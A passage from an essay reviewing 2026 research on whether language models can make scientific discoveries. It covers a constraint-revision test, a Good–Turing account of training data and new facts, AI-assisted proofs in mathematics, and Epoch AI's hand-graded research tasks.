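Balani and Panda also say that Planck had no data set to compress, which is wrong. In October 1900 he found a formula that fitted new measurements of the spectrum, and two months later he introduced the energy portions to derive it. Data therefore helped his jump more than Einstein's. Balani and Panda then argue that models face no physical consequences for being wrong that would force them to abandon a rule. As evidence, they cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 percent while its outputs became hardly more uncertain. That suggests that models can fail without detecting it. But to correct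 its mistakes, an AI system only needs to detect them, not suffer from them, and an experiment or a proof checker can help with that.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) describes a real case in which someone gave a model a diagram from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then verified, that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map matter from the distorted images of distant galaxies. The two fields use different names for the same objects, so an ordinary text search probably would not have connected them.

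Farmer says that one such case can refute the claim that abduction always requires a body, but can't show how often models succeed. The case refutes that claim only if it involved the relevant kind of abduction. Both structures already existed, and the model found that they were the same. Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent has a similar form, but he also had to work out a new theory from it.

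### A laboratory test of the second step

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (August 2026) tried to make the dispute measurable. They divided a jump into four steps and tested the second, in which a model has to give up its usual answer because new constraints rule it out.

Their simplest problem concerns a hidden collection of objects. One object is known, and a certain operation leaves it in place. Given only this, the natural assumption is that the collection contains nothing else. The researchers then add that the operation must move something, that doing it twice puts everything back, and that the collection has at most three objects. The only solution is to add two objects that swap places. A program that picked at random among the possible tables within the size limit would be right 12 percent of the time.

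Without the constraints, three of the best models (GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 attempts. When the constraints ruled that answer out, they gave the correct new one in 159 of 162. Across all 14 models, the ruled-out answer came back only once in 13,300 attempts, but this count treats wrong and unfinished answers as departures from the default. Two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, almost never gave the ruled-out answer but rarely found the right one either.

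The test shows that good models stop using a default when told that it is wrong. Zahavy asked where the new constraints come from, but here the experimenters supplied them, along with the form of the answer, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary program took about two seconds at most to search exhaustively on the six problems they checked that way, so the difficulty of Einstein's jump can't have come from solving such problems.

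### Facts that appear only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ask what kind of training data helps a model find new facts. They start from the Good–Turing estimate in statistics, which uses the share of observations that belong to kinds seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent.

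The same applies to facts in a training set. Call the share of facts that occur exactly once μ. A model whose probabilities match the real frequencies should put a probability of about μ on statements it hasn't seen. Some of these will be nonsense, and others will be plausible candidates. Suppose that each plausible candidate has a chance between α and β of being true, and that a fraction ρ of the model's unseen statements are nonsense. With plenty of data and accurate probabilities, the model's chance of stating a new truth then lies between

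α × (1 − ρ) × μ and β × μ.

If μ is 20 percent, ρ is one half, and 10 to 50 percent of candidates are true, the model's chance is between 1 and 10 percent. The same theory implies that discoveries come with errors. If half the candidates are true, a model will state one falsehood for every discovery among them.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two language models to find the formulas of materials. Each model received a list of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal that left out its composition, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a database as it stood in November 2024, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. Both models were originally trained on data from 2024 or earlier. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once.

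One model found 21.3 percent of the new materials within 16 attempts when its training data had none of these one-time examples, and 27.8 percent when it had only one-time examples. The trend also held for the other model and for a task about changing DNA sequences, and it didn't depend on how varied the training data were overall. It disappeared when the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, which made the model's probabilities less accurate. On new materials from the same version of the database as the training data, both discoveries and false answers became more common, as the theory predicts.

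This is some of the cleanest evidence that language models can state correct facts from outside their training data, because the dates make it easy to check. The models' second round of training did use worked reasoning by Claude Opus 5, whose own training data could have included the test materials, but that reasoning concerned only the training materials, and the trend was already there after the first round. The one-time examples matter less than the paper's emphasis suggests, since the model found more than a fifth of the materials without any. The discoveries are also modest. Chemists had already found these materials, and the question listed the elements to use, so the model only had to fill in a new entry in a familiar kind of table.

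### Mathematics in 2026

A version of Hassabis's test can use famous open problems instead of an old corpus. If the training text had contained a proof of a famous conjecture, mathematicians would almost certainly have known about it.

By this standard, AI systems have found a great deal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no more than four were solved in any year.

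These proofs contradict the claim that a language model can't produce anything absent from its training text, but it is harder to say how much of each proof is new. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes a physics result that clearly builds on an earlier one. Physicists had recently shown that certain interactions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, can occur under some conditions. With help from GPT-5.2 Pro, researchers found that the corresponding interactions between gravitons can occur too, although physicists had long assumed that they couldn't.

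Solving the spanning-tree problem took more than a transfer of this kind. The problem is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects a given set of towns, when the cost of each possible road is known. A simple method is to sort the roads by cost and, starting with the cheapest, build each one unless it would close a loop. For a million roads, sorting takes roughly 20 million comparisons. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of roads.

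They had come very close. In 1995, Karger, Klein and Tarjan achieved this on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. In 2000, Chazelle found an algorithm without random choices whose running time misses the target by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 in practice. Two years later, Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was.

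On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that reaches the target without random choices. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. If the algorithm works only by comparing costs, as is usual for this problem, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must reach the target too. In that case, people have had a solution since 2002 but didn't know it was one, so the model's contribution was still new.

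The other example is the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. It stated that any four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. In 1956, John Milnor had found "exotic" spheres, which match only continuously, in seven dimensions. Michael Freedman's work from the early 1980s made it possible to recognize a continuous match in four dimensions. The difficulty was proving that no smooth match exists, and several promising candidates had turned out to be the ordinary sphere. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had constructed exotic spheres, in six papers dated December 4. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

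Outsiders can check these results much more easily than they can study how the models found them. Anyone can run a Lean proof, and specialists can read the spanning-tree paper. But outsiders can't use OpenAI's internal model or search either model's training text for earlier versions of the main ideas. They also can't tell how much of the success came from training on examples, how much from training on rewards, and how much from trying many approaches and discarding those that failed. The results therefore show what the whole system can find, but not that gradient descent on examples would have been enough.

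Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 and published in July 2026. The conjecture concerned formulas that use addition and multiplication to turn several numbers into equally many others. According to the conjecture, if such a formula stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another formula of this kind reverses it. A formula that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output refutes the conjecture. Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculation, which is easier than checking a long proof.

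*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, August 2026) argues that AI's successes are mostly of this kind. In Gangloff's view, current systems are good at finding an example or construction that meets a stated requirement, but much worse at inventing a new kind of object. Galois did this when he explained which equations have solutions in roots by studying groups of rearrangements. Gangloff's other example is Alan Turing, who saw, without being asked to search for a new mathematical object, that the work of a human clerk following rules could become one.

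The count by djbinder is evidence against the simplest version of this view. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis is also a statement about infinitely many cases, so no single example could prove it. But an algorithm and an exotic sphere are both constructions, even if they need a difficult proof. People had also already stated all these problems and thought them important enough to list, so the results are little evidence of whether a model would have come up with the problems itself.

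### Research without a proof checker

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models less well-defined tasks, drawn from its own work, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had produced the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

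Selection is one reason for the contrast with mathematics. Mathematicians publish the proofs that work, and nobody knows how many attempts failed, whereas Epoch graded everything it received. GPT-6.2 Astra might also seem unoriginal if it were judged by its average attempt at a famous open problem.

Most good proofs and papers reuse existing ideas, so reuse isn't a failing in itself, but the result should also go beyond those ideas. This is easy to check for a mathematical problem, because a proof either settles the question or it doesn't. A research report can look finished even if it only repeats familiar ideas. The models Epoch tested also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them write many reports and choose the best would probably help much less than it does in mathematics, where a proof checker can be used to select a correct proof.
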